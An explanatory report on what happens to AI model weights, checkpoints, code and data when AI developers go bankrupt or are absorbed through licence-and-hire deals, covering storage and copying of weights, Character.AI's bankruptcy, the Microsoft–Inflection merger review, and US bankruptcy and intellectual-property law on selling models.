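# What happens to model weights and code when AI companies fail

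## What is left when an AI company fails?

An AI developer's main product is a trained model, and the core of a model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable software and hardware can run the model. Weights are ordinary computer files, so they can outlast the company that made them. When a developer goes bankrupt, closes or is absorbed by a larger firm, either someone decides what happens to the files or they stay on a rented server until the account lapses. Creditors care because the files may be worth money, and customers care because they may have built products on the model. The safety concern is that a capable model can pass to people who lack the tests, filters and staff its developer had in place. These questions already apply to Character.AI, a US company whose chatbots play invented characters, which filed for bankruptcy in October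 2026.

### What the company leaves behind

The weights are one item among many, and a buyer needs different items for different purposes.

| Item | What it is | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The model's numbers at the end of training | Running the model, or training it further |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the weights from earlier points in training | Going back to undo a later step, or resuming from there |
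| Inference code | Software that loads the weights and produces answers | Running the model at a bearable speed and cost |
| Training code | The programs and settings that turn data into weights | Repeating or continuing the training |
| Training data | Text, images, worked examples, human ratings | Rebuilding the model, or training a different one |
| Evaluation results | Records of tests, including tests for dangerous abilities | Knowing what the model can do and where it fails |
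| Safety classifiers | Separate, smaller models that screen requests and answers | Blocking misuse in a running service |
| User data | Accounts, conversations, feedback | Keeping the service going; further training, where privacy law allows |
| Contracts | Agreements for computing, data licences, customers | Hardware, lawful data and income |
| Staff knowledge | What the engineers know and never wrote down | Making the other nine items work together |

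Nobody has a good idea of what a failed AI company's assets will sell for. *The New Distressed Asset*, an article by two lawyers at the US firm Spencer Fane, argues that the most valuable property may never have appeared on the company's balance sheet: years of technical discussion in Slack, the GitHub and Jira records of how engineers reached their decisions, and people's ratings of the model's answers. Other developers want such text to train on. The article ranks contracts for servers and computing a close second. Yet it also suggests that a fine-tuned model, meaning one made by training an existing model further, may be the most valuable single asset and may represent tens of millions of dollars of investment. These rankings are hard to reconcile, and the article cites no completed sale that would show which is right. A fine-tuned model's value also depends heavily on the model it was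 made from. If that was an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, a buyer can get the original for free and is paying only for what the further training added.

Some of a model's safeguards are in its weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. The French developer Mistral reports that its largest model, Mistral Large 4, refused 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks in the company's own tests. Other safeguards are separate programs, such as Shieldstral, a safety classifier that Mistral introduced in August 2026 and that is far smaller than the company's main models. A buyer who takes only the main weights gets the trained refusals but not the separate screening. The refusals may not last either if the weights become public. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) stated that there was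 no reliable way to prevent harmful modification of a model once its weights were public.

### Running a model and rebuilding it

Weights come at the end of a long chain of work. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, describe that chain as a graph. Its points are artifacts, such as a body of text or a set of weights, and its arrows are computations that turn some artifacts into others. Write C for the raw text, S for a set of training examples, M₁ for the model after its first, general training and M₂ for the finished model. In the simplest case:

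{C} → {M₁}

{M₁, S} → {M₂}

The upper arrow is pre-training, with all its code and settings, and the lower one is fine-tuning. Someone who holds only M₂ can run it but cannot repeat either stage. If the sale also includes the checkpoint M₁, the examples S and the fine-tuning code, the buyer can redo the fine-tuning and correct mistakes in it. Rebuilding M₁ also requires the raw text and the pre-training code and settings.

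Many published models come without the information needed to reproduce them. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records that Mistral put the model's weights online but gave no information about the data for pre-training or fine-tuning. Outsiders can therefore run and adapt Large 3 but cannot reproduce it. A buyer who acquired only the weights of a bankrupt developer's model would be unable to reproduce that model for the same reason.

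Anyone with a model's weights and some data can fine-tune it, which is easier than rebuilding it, but they lack the developer's own means of improving it. Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026, then gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at a task. According to Mistral, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral measured the lower figure itself, so the exact size of the gain is somewhat uncertain. A buyer of the preview weights alone would have had an outdated model before the end of the month, without the practice tasks, scoring programs, machines and people that produced the gain.

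The buyer of a small specialised model may well find it cheaper to train a new one than to sort through a failed company's files. Lin and colleagues trained a search-ranking model from scratch, running most of their experiments on no more than a handful of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Mistral used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors to train Large 4, according to *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), a report on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. Few buyers could train a model on that scale themselves.

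### Copying is cheap and running is expensive

One multiplication gives the approximate size of a weights file: the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) times the bytes that each one takes. Mistral (2026) lists Large 4 at 1.05 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, a common precision in training:

1.05 × 10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2.1 × 10¹² bytes, or 2.1 terabytes

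A single portable drive can hold about 2.1 terabytes of model weights. Copying them takes 28 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second and less than five hours over a fast home line of 1 gigabit per second.

Storing each parameter less precisely shrinks the file. At one byte per parameter, the model should take up 1.05 terabytes, and Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model on one's own machines, lists the actual file at 1.1 terabytes. At half a byte, it should take up 525 gigabytes, but Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, an article for the French site Mac4Ever, reports about 610. The file is larger than calculated because compressed formats also store scaling factors and usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Unsloth's smallest version takes up about 233 gigabytes and, by the company's own measure, retains 91% of the full model's accuracy.

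To run the model at a useful speed, a machine has to hold all of those weights in fast memory. Large 4 is a "mixture of experts" model. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that only four of its 128 specialised sub-networks, or experts, plus one that always runs, take part in each step, so about 52 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces computation but not memory use, since the next step may use different experts. All the examples Mistral supplies with the model use eight GPUs. Lautier reports that Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre GPUs for the 610-gigabyte version. By comparison, a gaming computer typically has 16 to 32 gigabytes of main memory.

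People can get around the hardware barrier if they accept slower output. Spider's Web reports that the team at Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models, ran Large 4 on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens (word fragments) a second. Mistral's own four-bit file would not fit in that memory, so the team presumably used a more heavily compressed version. Fifteen tokens a second is enough for one patient user but far too slow for a business with thousands of customers. People who need more speed can rent GPUs by the hour. Hardware therefore limits who can offer a big model to the public much more than it limits who can run one privately.

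### Where the copies are

Because copying costs so little, copies accumulate. During training, the cluster periodically saves a checkpoint so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. These files often include the optimiser's running averages, which the training program uses to decide how to adjust each weight next. That can make them several times larger than the weights alone, and more useful to someone who wants to continue training. The company then copies the finished weights to the servers that answer users, often in rented cloud accounts in several regions. Engineers make working copies for experiments, and backup systems duplicate the files they cover.

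Partners hold further copies. Mistral's releases show how widely a model can spread, although the company is not failing (news.at reports that it raised three billion euros in September 2026). The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* lists Hugging Face, Amazon Bedrock, Azure Foundry, IBM WatsonX and Together AI among the platforms that offered Large 3. Microsoft tells its cloud customers that they can export the weights and run them on their own premises. The software company Red Hat distributes a compressed version, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, under its own name. Compression changes the file, so a search for exact duplicates of the original would miss it.

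Mistral can name the platforms it dealt with, but it cannot list every customer who exported a copy of its weights or everyone who passed one on. A developer that keeps its weights secret has far fewer copies to trace, but it can still miss some if its records of who copied what are incomplete. In a collapsing company, the only engineer who remembers an old storage account may leave before anyone lists the copies. Incomplete records also make it hard to prove that a company has deleted a model.

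### Who decides what happens to the models

"Failure" covers several legal events, and each puts different people in charge of the company's files. US legal categories are a useful guide, though other countries classify these events differently.

A company that can still pay its debts may simply close. Its directors have the most choice in this case and, usually with the shareholders' approval, can sell, publish or erase the weights. They have less choice as debts grow, because creditors can challenge a company that gives away valuable property while it owes them money.

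A company in deeper trouble may sell its assets outside court. The directors negotiate the sale, but a lender with a claim on the assets normally has to agree to it. If the company defaults, that lender may seize the assets and sell them itself. The company may instead hand everything to an independent person, called an assignee, who sells it for the creditors' benefit. These sales are quick and often private, so the public may never learn who bought a model.

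In Chapter 11 bankruptcy the company keeps operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Its managers normally stay in place and propose what to do with the models. Creditors can object, and a judge must approve any sale outside the ordinary course of business. Under Chapter 7 the business ends, and a trustee replaces the managers and sells what the company owned to raise money for creditors. The trustee doesn't need any experience with AI. Spencer Fane warns that a conventional restructuring adviser could overlook an AI company's data archives. Such an adviser could just as easily miss an unlabelled folder of checkpoints. Under either chapter the court deals only with the estate, meaning whatever the company owned or had rights in when it filed, and Henderson and Lemley doubt how far the law recognises rights in weights.

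When a larger firm absorbs an AI developer, the two companies negotiate what happens to the model weights and code. If the larger firm buys the whole developer, it controls the weights, subject to existing contracts and the law. If it only hires the key staff and licenses the technology, the original company still owns the weights but may have hardly anyone left who understands them.

A company can go through more than one of these events. For example, a company that fails to find a buyer in Chapter 11 may end up in a Chapter 7 liquidation. People with formal authority over the weights and code can do little with them without the passwords and the money for storage. If a company outside bankruptcy stops paying its cloud bill, the provider may close the account and erase its contents, so the model can be lost without anyone deciding to delete it.

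### Six outcomes for a model

Whoever is in charge can sell the model, which transfers whatever rights the seller has in it, or license it, which lets somebody else use it while the owner keeps those rights. The owner can also publish the weights for anyone to download, delete them, or shelve them by keeping the files but no longer running the model. The weights can also leak through theft or carelessness, without any decision by the owner.

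Several of these outcomes can apply to the same model, since some concern the rights in it and others concern particular copies. Large 4 is both published and licensed. According to news.at, anyone may download it, train it further and use it commercially, but a company needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. Its predecessor, Large 3, was published and has since been partly shelved. Mistral (2025) gives its release date as 2 December 2025 and its deprecation date, from which the company directs new users to Large 4, as 31 October 2026. Copies of Large 3 elsewhere work as well as before. A failed developer could leave a messier situation, in which one firm owns the weights, another still has a licence to them, and a former employee has a checkpoint on a drive at home.

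The order of events also matters because some outcomes limit what can happen later. An owner can sell or publish a shelved model years later. Publication and leaks are nearly irreversible, and after either, a buyer can no longer expect to be the only one with the model. Deletion is final only if it reaches every copy, including any that people forgot to list.

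## What happens to the models when a larger company absorbs the developer?

A larger company can get most of what it wants from an AI developer without buying it. In a licence-and-hire deal, also called an "acquihire" or "reverse acquihire", the larger company hires the developer's key staff and pays to license its technology. The developer continues as a smaller company that still owns its models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all made such deals in 2024. The models' position is more complicated than after an outright purchase, because two companies have rights to the same technology.

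### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection AI is the best-documented case, because the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated it. The fullest account is the CMA's decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s Hiring of Certain Former Employees of Inflection* (2024), though the CMA removed the prices and many other details before publishing it. Inflection trained its own models and used them to run Pi, a free chatbot designed for friendly, supportive conversation. Investors valued the company at $4 billion when it was barely a year old, according to Observer's *Inflection AI’s Second Act With CEO Sean White* (2026).

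Inflection and its shareholders agreed, in return for a payment, to give up any legal claims against Microsoft over the hiring of Inflection's staff, and Microsoft's job offers depended on that agreement. Almost the whole team then moved to Microsoft, including two of the three co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan.

Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement, so Inflection could still sell the technology or license it to others. Fortune (2024), citing Forbes, reported in March that no intellectual property was changing hands. That was true of ownership, but Microsoft gained the right to use the technology.

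Observer, citing Reuters, puts Microsoft's payment at about $650 million, largely to compensate Inflection's investors. Mascarenhas and Holmes reported in *Microsoft-backed Inflection Arranges Unusual Payout for Startup’s Investors* that Inflection had told its investors they would get back everything they had put in. Investors can lose nearly all their money when a startup shuts down, so they have a strong reason to accept a deal in which the company loses its staff.

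Microsoft also helped the remaining company keep going. It increased Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. Some engineers who had moved to Microsoft agreed to give Inflection technical support for a limited period. Inflection needed this help because its new employees were taking over a model they had not built.

Microsoft didn't buy the whole company, and Inflection kept Pi and its model at least partly because Microsoft didn't want them. Microsoft told the CMA that it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and had no interest in a second one, in Pi's users or in another trademark.

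### What the buyers paid and what they received

Few of the prices are official. When Character.AI announced its deal with Google in August 2024, it said the deal would increase its funding but, as Reuters reported, did not disclose the amount. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Founders Rejoin Google in Major Licensing Deal Amid AI Antitrust Concerns*, citing Bloomberg, put the buyout of existing investors at a valuation of $2.5 billion. That was well above the company's previous valuation of $1 billion but only half the valuation it had discussed with investors a year earlier. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the payout as $88 a share. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Google had paid about $2.7 billion. This figure can differ from the $2.5 billion because it is a payment rather than a valuation of the company.

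Amazon licensed models that month from Covariant, a developer of AI for warehouse robots, and did not disclose the price either. According to the Wikipedia entry *Covariant (company)*, a whistleblower later complained to US agencies that Amazon had agreed to pay $380 million, plus $20 million a year after the deal closed. Covariant had raised $222 million in total, according to the same entry, so the deal could have repaid every investor if the complaint is accurate.

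Less information is available about the other two deals. Amazon hired the founders of Adept, a developer of AI agents, in June 2024, in a deal that GeekWire likened to the one with Covariant. Google made a deal with Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, in July 2025. It bought a licence and hired the chief executive and some employees without taking a stake, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups*.

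| Deal | Price | What the buyer licensed | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million, from press reports; the CMA removed the official figure | All intellectual property relevant to developing models and chatbots | Almost the whole team |
| Adept and Amazon, June 2024 | Not announced | Agent technology, models and some datasets, according to Adept | Founders and other staff |
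| Character.AI and Google, August 2024 | About $2.5 to $2.7 billion, from press reports | Its language-model technology at the time | Both founders and 30 researchers, out of about 130 staff |
| Covariant and Amazon, August 2024 | $400 million in all, according to a whistleblower | Models for controlling robots | Three founders and about a quarter of the staff |
| Windsurf and Google, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion, from press reports | Coding technology | Chief executive and some staff |

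None of these companies is known to have confirmed handing over weights. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) saw Inflection's licence but removed the list of licensed items from its published decision. A licence that broad could well include the weights. But Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted the licence so its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit, which doesn't require copying any files. Microsoft may still have held a copy, because Inflection planned to offer its latest model, Inflection 2.5, through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Hosting a model doesn't by itself give the host a right to modify it or build on it.

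Amazon had a more obvious use for Covariant's weights than Google had for Character.AI's. Amazon announced that it would receive a licence to Covariant's "robotic foundation models", and *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*, another DeepLearning.AI article, identifies the model as RFM-1, which enables robots to follow instructions in text or images. Covariant maintained hundreds of robots, while Amazon had more than 750,000. To use the model across that fleet, Amazon would probably need either the weights or a fast connection to someone else's servers. The researchers Google hired from Character.AI went to work on Gemini, Google's family of models, where their knowledge was probably worth more than a finished model built for role-play.

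### When hiring and licensing count as a merger

The Inflection deal raised the question of whether a company can merge with another without buying it. The CMA can review a deal only if two "enterprises" have stopped being distinct, and UK law defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. Acquiring resources separately, such as by renting servers and recruiting engineers one at a time, does not count as a merger. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have bought piece by piece on the open market, and whether the extra value came from the pieces having already worked together at Inflection.

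Microsoft argued that it had acquired only some of the ingredients of a business. It said the employees had resigned and accepted offers individually, and that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted. Inflection still owned its products and intellectual property and could license them to anyone. Microsoft also pointed out that it had not taken over Pi, its users or their data.

The CMA rejected this argument. It found that the team and its shared knowledge would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence, because AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless skilled people keep developing it. The licence strengthened the case, since Microsoft had both almost all of Inflection's employees and the right to use what they had made. The former Inflection staff could immediately continue developing consumer AI products, with established projects and methods that Microsoft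 could not have gained by hiring people who had never worked together.

In 2015, the UK Supreme Court ruled on a case about SeaFrance, a ferry operator that had gone into liquidation before new owners bought its ships and took on many of its former crew. The court accepted that this could be a merger. A company that hires a failed AI developer's team and buys its models from a liquidator could therefore face a merger review in the UK, even though the developer has stopped trading.

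Inflection's UK turnover was too low to trigger a review, so the CMA relied on a different test, which requires the merged businesses to supply at least 25% of some product in the UK. It estimated Microsoft and Inflection's combined share of visits to chatbot websites at 60–70%. Most of that share came from OpenAI's ChatGPT, which the CMA counted as part of Microsoft's business, and Inflection added no more than five percentage points.

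That small share also explains why the CMA cleared the deal in September 2024. Pi had struggled to grow or keep its audience, and competitors could easily copy its features if users came to value them. None of the business customers that had considered Inflection's models identified anything that made them more attractive than established suppliers' models. The decision gives regulators a way to review licence-and-hire deals, but it did not change who held Inflection's models.

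In the US, companies must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before they complete a merger above a certain size. Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) gives the threshold as $133.9 million for 2026. An exclusive licence can count as the purchase of an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally doesn't, and neither does hiring people. A deal that combines a non-exclusive licence with hiring may therefore need no notification, even if it is worth billions.

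US officials became openly suspicious of acquihires in 2026. Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) reported that in January the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in an interview that the agency was beginning to check whether these deals were attempts to avoid merger review. Officials also worried that a large company might use one to cripple a young competitor without buying it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026) reported that in March the FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements. By June the agency was asking the public whether its notification rules covered them adequately, MLex (2026) reported.

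The Justice Department has gone further in one case, investigating whether Nvidia tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny when it licensed technology from Groq, a designer of AI chips, and hired Groq's chief executive in December 2025. National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* cites estimates of about $17 billion and $20 billion for the deal. Two people with knowledge of the inquiry said that the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not require it to undo the deal, according to The Indian Express's *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*. A fine alone would leave the staff, the licence and the technology where they are. Three Democratic senators have urged the agencies to block or reverse any deals that break antitrust law, according to the American Action Forum, a US policy institute.

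### What the smaller companies did with their models

Inflection turned from consumers to business customers. In *The new Inflection*, its statement on the day of the deal, the company promised to open an API, which would let other companies' software use its models. In August 2024 it limited free use of Pi to reduce the load on its GPUs, according to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024). It also prepared to let users export their conversations.

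Inflection still released models after losing most of its staff. Maginative's *Inflection AI Unveils Enterprise Offering with New Inflection 3.0 Models* describes two of them, one that powers Pi and another for tasks that require following instructions exactly. But the company appears to have given up competing at the frontier. When Tech Brew (2025) interviewed Sean White, who became chief executive after the deal, the interviewer noted that he had said elsewhere that the company was no longer focused on building next-generation frontier models.

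Pi is still running more than two years after the deal, though probably on different models. OpenRouter, a website that sells access to many developers' models, listed two Inflection models on its *Inflection* page in 2026, including Inflection 3 Pi. In July 2026 Inflection AI (2026) announced that Pi ran on a set of "custom fine-tuned models". It did not name the models it had fine-tuned, which could be its own older ones, open-weight models from other developers, or a mixture. It is also unclear whether anyone still uses Inflection 2.5, the model Pi ran on when Microsoft hired the team. Users might not notice a replacement, because the chatbot's name and style can stay the same when the weights change.

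Character.AI made a similar change more openly. The Decoder reported that the company had pre-trained its own language models until its deal with Google. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that it then planned to stop developing its own and use open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Data Phoenix, a technology news site, instead describes a plan to combine the company's own models with those of other developers. Both accounts could be right if Character.AI kept running its existing models while building new ones on other companies' weights. In October, Fortune (2024) described the company's retreat as a sign of how few firms could still afford to compete in making large models.

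Character.AI kept the right to license its technology to others, and it tried to do so again after filing for bankruptcy in October 2026. Disney, which had also hired several of its technical staff, offered $20 million for a non-exclusive licence, Mint reported. That is less than 1% of what Google reportedly paid two years earlier for its own non-exclusive licence and the founders. The prices aren't directly comparable, because the technology had aged and Character.AI had much less bargaining power. Still, the gap suggests that Google paid mainly for the people.

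Covariant also continued as a separate company. Michel (2024), in *Amazon hires three of the founders of AI robotics company Covariant*, reported that Ted Stinson and Tianhao Zhang would take over its leadership. However, the whistleblower alleged that the terms restricted Covariant's ability to sell its technology to other companies and left it a "zombie". The FTC confirmed that it was reviewing the complaint, but the allegation remains unproven. If it is true, the models were much less valuable to Covariant than the word "non-exclusive" implies, because it owned them but could not earn much from them. Adept announced in 2024 that it would keep using its existing in-house models in its products, but little is publicly known about how long it did so.

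### Do these deals rescue the technology?

The case for licence-and-hire deals is that a developer that can't raise more money might otherwise close and let its models disappear, whereas a deal brings in cash and keeps the company in business. The Inflection case offers some support for this. The Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Inflection would have faced significant challenges in winning customers and achieving its plans even without the deal. Observer found the company still operating in August 2026, with about 60 staff and no new outside funding. Groq has done better. It still sells cloud computing and announced in August 2026 that it was raising $350 million, although part of that was to come from Nvidia.

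Critics reply that the surviving companies are often too weak to do much with what they own. The law firm Torys (2026) describes them as "often hollowed-out entities" that lack the people and leadership to compete. The CMA similarly expected AI intellectual property to lose its competitive value without a skilled team to develop it. Dick (2026), writing about Character.AI's bankruptcy for the legal news service Law360, notes that preserving value in an AI venture can depend on unfinished technology and the employees who know how to develop it.

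Much of the disagreement is about what it means to maintain a model, since keeping one running takes far fewer resources than building a competitive successor. Inflection and Character.AI both kept their chatbots online for at least two years after their deals but moved away from building large models of their own. So the critics are mostly right about successors but too pessimistic about keeping a service running.

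Deal money that goes to shareholders can't pay for the developer's GPUs. At Inflection the money went largely to investors, and the Character.AI deal included a buyout of investors' shares. By the time of its bankruptcy, Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month because of the cost of computing and AI staff. It also faced lawsuits and government investigations over alleged harm to children, so the Google deal can't fully explain its failure. Nobody can know whether the company would have lasted longer with its founders and without Google's money.

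Overall, these deals preserve investors' money and the team's knowledge better than they preserve the models. The former Inflection team continued its work on consumer AI inside Microsoft, while the models stayed with a smaller company that had good reasons to replace them with another developer's.

### When the buyer takes the whole company

In an outright purchase, the buyer typically acquires the developer's shares, and the developer can continue as a subsidiary that still owns the weights. The developer doesn't have to list the model files to hand over, because the buyer now owns the company that holds them. The buyer also gets the checkpoints, training code and records, which a licence may leave out. It takes on the developer's existing contracts too, so licences the developer granted before the sale usually remain in force.

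Days after Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology, Cognition, the developer of the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company. Cognition said it was acquiring Windsurf's intellectual property, product and brand, and that the remaining employees would join it. The purchase gave Cognition full ownership of SWE-1, a family of coding models Windsurf had already released. Cognition kept the name for SWE-1.5, released in October 2025, but said it had trained the new model on top of another developer's open-weight model.

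SpaceX gained control of the Grok models when it bought their developer, xAI, in February 2026. xAI had already published the weights of some older versions, so SpaceX does not have exclusive control of those.

The same limit applied when Databricks, a US data company, agreed in 2023 to buy the model developer MosaicML for about $1.3 billion. MosaicML had published the weights of its MPT models shortly before. The team then built a new model, DBRX, which Databricks released in 2024. Later that year, Databricks retired the MPT models from its paid service. The service's customers had to switch to something else, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

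## Who owns the weights, and can a bankruptcy court sell them?

A company that buys a developer's shares gets the weights along with everything else. In bankruptcy, a buyer usually takes selected assets and leaves the company and its debts behind, so lawyers have to work out what the company owns and which rights come with those assets. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) found "virtually no" bankruptcy cases that show how courts will treat AI assets. The best-known case, Builder.ai's 2025 bankruptcy, was mostly about alleged fraud.

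### What the estate owns

Under section 541 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt company's estate includes its weights files and whatever rights the company had in them when it filed. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues stress in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* that bankruptcy doesn't enlarge those rights. If the company only had permission to use a model, the estate has only that permission.

Companies usually protect weights as trade secrets. A trade secret must be valuable because others don't have it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* warns that a failing company may struggle to show that it took those steps, since it has often cut spending on security and staff. Nolan and Fitzgerald, in *Developing an IP Strategy for Protecting AI Assets and Outputs*, note that trade secret law only protects against people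 who obtain the secret by "improper means", such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidentiality. It doesn't stop a competitor from independently training a similar model.

Copyright would be more useful, because the owner could act against people who copied the file without knowing it was stolen. But US copyright requires a human author. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights probably fail this test, because engineers choose the data and the training method while an automated process sets the billions of numbers. They compare this to prompting an image generator, which the US Copyright Office generally doesn't regard as authorship of the picture. They also argue that weights are functional, and copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation.

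One objection is that courts protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights. A developer could instead claim that its weights are a compilation of its training data, but it rarely owns that data. The claim would also help the copyright owners suing AI companies, who also argue that models contain the works used to train them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports no settled precedent on the question.

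A court can sell weights despite these doubts. The buyer gets the files, the trade secret and the right to sue anyone who took a copy improperly. But the buyer may have no good claim against a stranger who downloads a leaked copy. When unofficial copies of Meta's Llama model appeared online, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to the sites hosting them. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

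### How a section 363 sale works

The company normally hires an investment bank to find buyers. The bank sends out a short description that contains no secrets, and buyers who want to know more sign a confidentiality agreement. They can then read contracts, accounts and technical documents in an online data room.

Bidders can find out how well the model works without getting a copy of the weights. The company can let them send test questions to the model on its own servers, or run their tests for them. This is much safer than handing over the files, because a losing bidder might keep a copy. That would break its agreement, but somebody would have to discover the copy and pay for a lawsuit to enforce it.

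Anyone can read most filings in a US bankruptcy case, but this doesn't expose the weights, because a sale agreement only has to identify the files. Training methods and test results are at greater risk, since a dispute about them could put the details in a filing. Section 107(b) of the Bankruptcy Code requires judges to protect trade secrets on request, but judges disagree about how far confidentiality should go. In the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, a New York judge refused to seal individual customers' names and said that exceptions to public disclosure must be "very narrow", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI). A Delaware district judge later declined to follow that ruling and kept customers' names secret in the case of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ABI reported. Either judge would probably have sealed a secret training method, which has a stronger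 claim to protection than a customer's name.

Confidentiality can also hide safety problems. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reported that state attorneys general had complained that bidders for Character.AI received information about its safety failures that the court had not.

The company chooses one of the early bidders as the stalking horse, whose bid sets the minimum for the auction. It then asks the judge to approve the bidding rules. These often include a break-up fee, which compensates the stalking horse if another bidder wins. Character.AI proposed a fee of $350,000. Rival bidders have to beat the first offer by more than the fee, so a high fee can discourage them. A licence can go through the same process as an outright sale. Disney's proposed $20 million licence from Character.AI needed court approval and was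 open to higher offers, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

If other qualified bidders appear, the company holds an auction and chooses the "highest or otherwise best" offer, which can be a lower bid that is more likely to close. The company might also use this standard to favour a buyer with a good safety team, but creditors would probably object if this cost them much money.

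Creditors, licensors, regulators and the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who monitors bankruptcies, can all object to the sale. At the final hearing, the judge asks whether the company has a sound business reason to sell, whether it ran a fair process and whether the buyer acted in good faith. Section 363 doesn't require the judge to consider whether the buyer can run a capable model safely, although a foreign buyer may face a separate national-security review. Once a sale to a good-faith buyer closes, an appeal usually can't undo it. Even if an appeal could undo the sale, the buyer might already have made copies of the weights that nobody could trace.

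The process can move quickly. Character.AI filed on 12 October 2026 and scheduled its auction for 1 December, 50 days later.

### What "free and clear" covers

Lenders often secure a loan with a lien, a claim on particular property that they can enforce if the borrower doesn't pay. In a sale "free and clear", the lien moves from the property to the money the buyer pays. A judge can approve such a sale if the lender consents or if one of four other conditions holds, such as a genuine dispute about whether the lien is valid.

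A bankruptcy court's sale order is "only as good as the estate's title", according to the law firm Baker Donelson, so a buyer can't acquire weights that the company used but didn't own. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code may also let customers with licences keep some of their rights.

Disputed training data is a bigger problem. Spencer Fane warns that a sale order can protect a buyer from claims about what the bankrupt company did, but not necessarily from claims about how the buyer uses the model. If the company trained on books without permission, the buyer may be protected from a lawsuit over the training but still face one over the model's answers.

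Even moving the files could infringe copyright. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a model contains a copy of a protected work in the legal sense, anyone who downloads the weights to a company server makes another unlawful copy. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in weights a fixed copy, though the article notes that the office cited no case to support this. AI companies usually argue that models memorise very little. A buyer's risk therefore depends on the model, and the buyer can estimate it before bidding by testing how much protected text the model reproduces.

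### Models built on another company's technology

Many AI companies don't own the model behind their product. Chafetz and colleagues distinguish a company that has fine-tuned a licensed model and holds the resulting files from one that only sends requests to another company's model over the internet. The second company has no weights to sell, only an access contract, which it may not be able to transfer.

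Under Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt company can "assume" a contract, keeping it and meeting its terms, or "reject" it and stop performing. It can also assign a contract to a buyer, usually even if the contract forbids this. Section 365(c)(1) makes an exception where non-bankruptcy law lets the other party refuse a substitute for the bankrupt company. Non-exclusive patent and copyright licences generally fall within this exception, so a buyer can't take them over without the licensor's consent.

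Courts disagree about whether the bankrupt company can keep such a licence for its own use. The statute bars a company from assuming (keeping) "or" assigning it. Courts that apply the "hypothetical" test read "or" literally, so if the licensor could refuse a hypothetical buyer, the company can't keep the licence without consent, even if it has no plan to transfer it. Courts that apply the "actual" test ask whether the company really intends to assign the licence. The hypothetical test is closer to the statute's wording, but it lets a licensor withdraw technology from a customer whose only change is that it filed for bankruptcy. Morgan Lewis sets out which courts follow each test, including a third named after the Footstar case.

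| Test | Where it applies | Can the company keep the licence? | Can it assign the licence to a buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | Only with consent | Only with consent |
| Actual | First and Fifth Circuits | Yes, if it doesn't intend to assign it | Only with consent |
| Footstar | Bankruptcy court for the Southern District of New York | Yes, unless a trustee has taken over | Only with consent |

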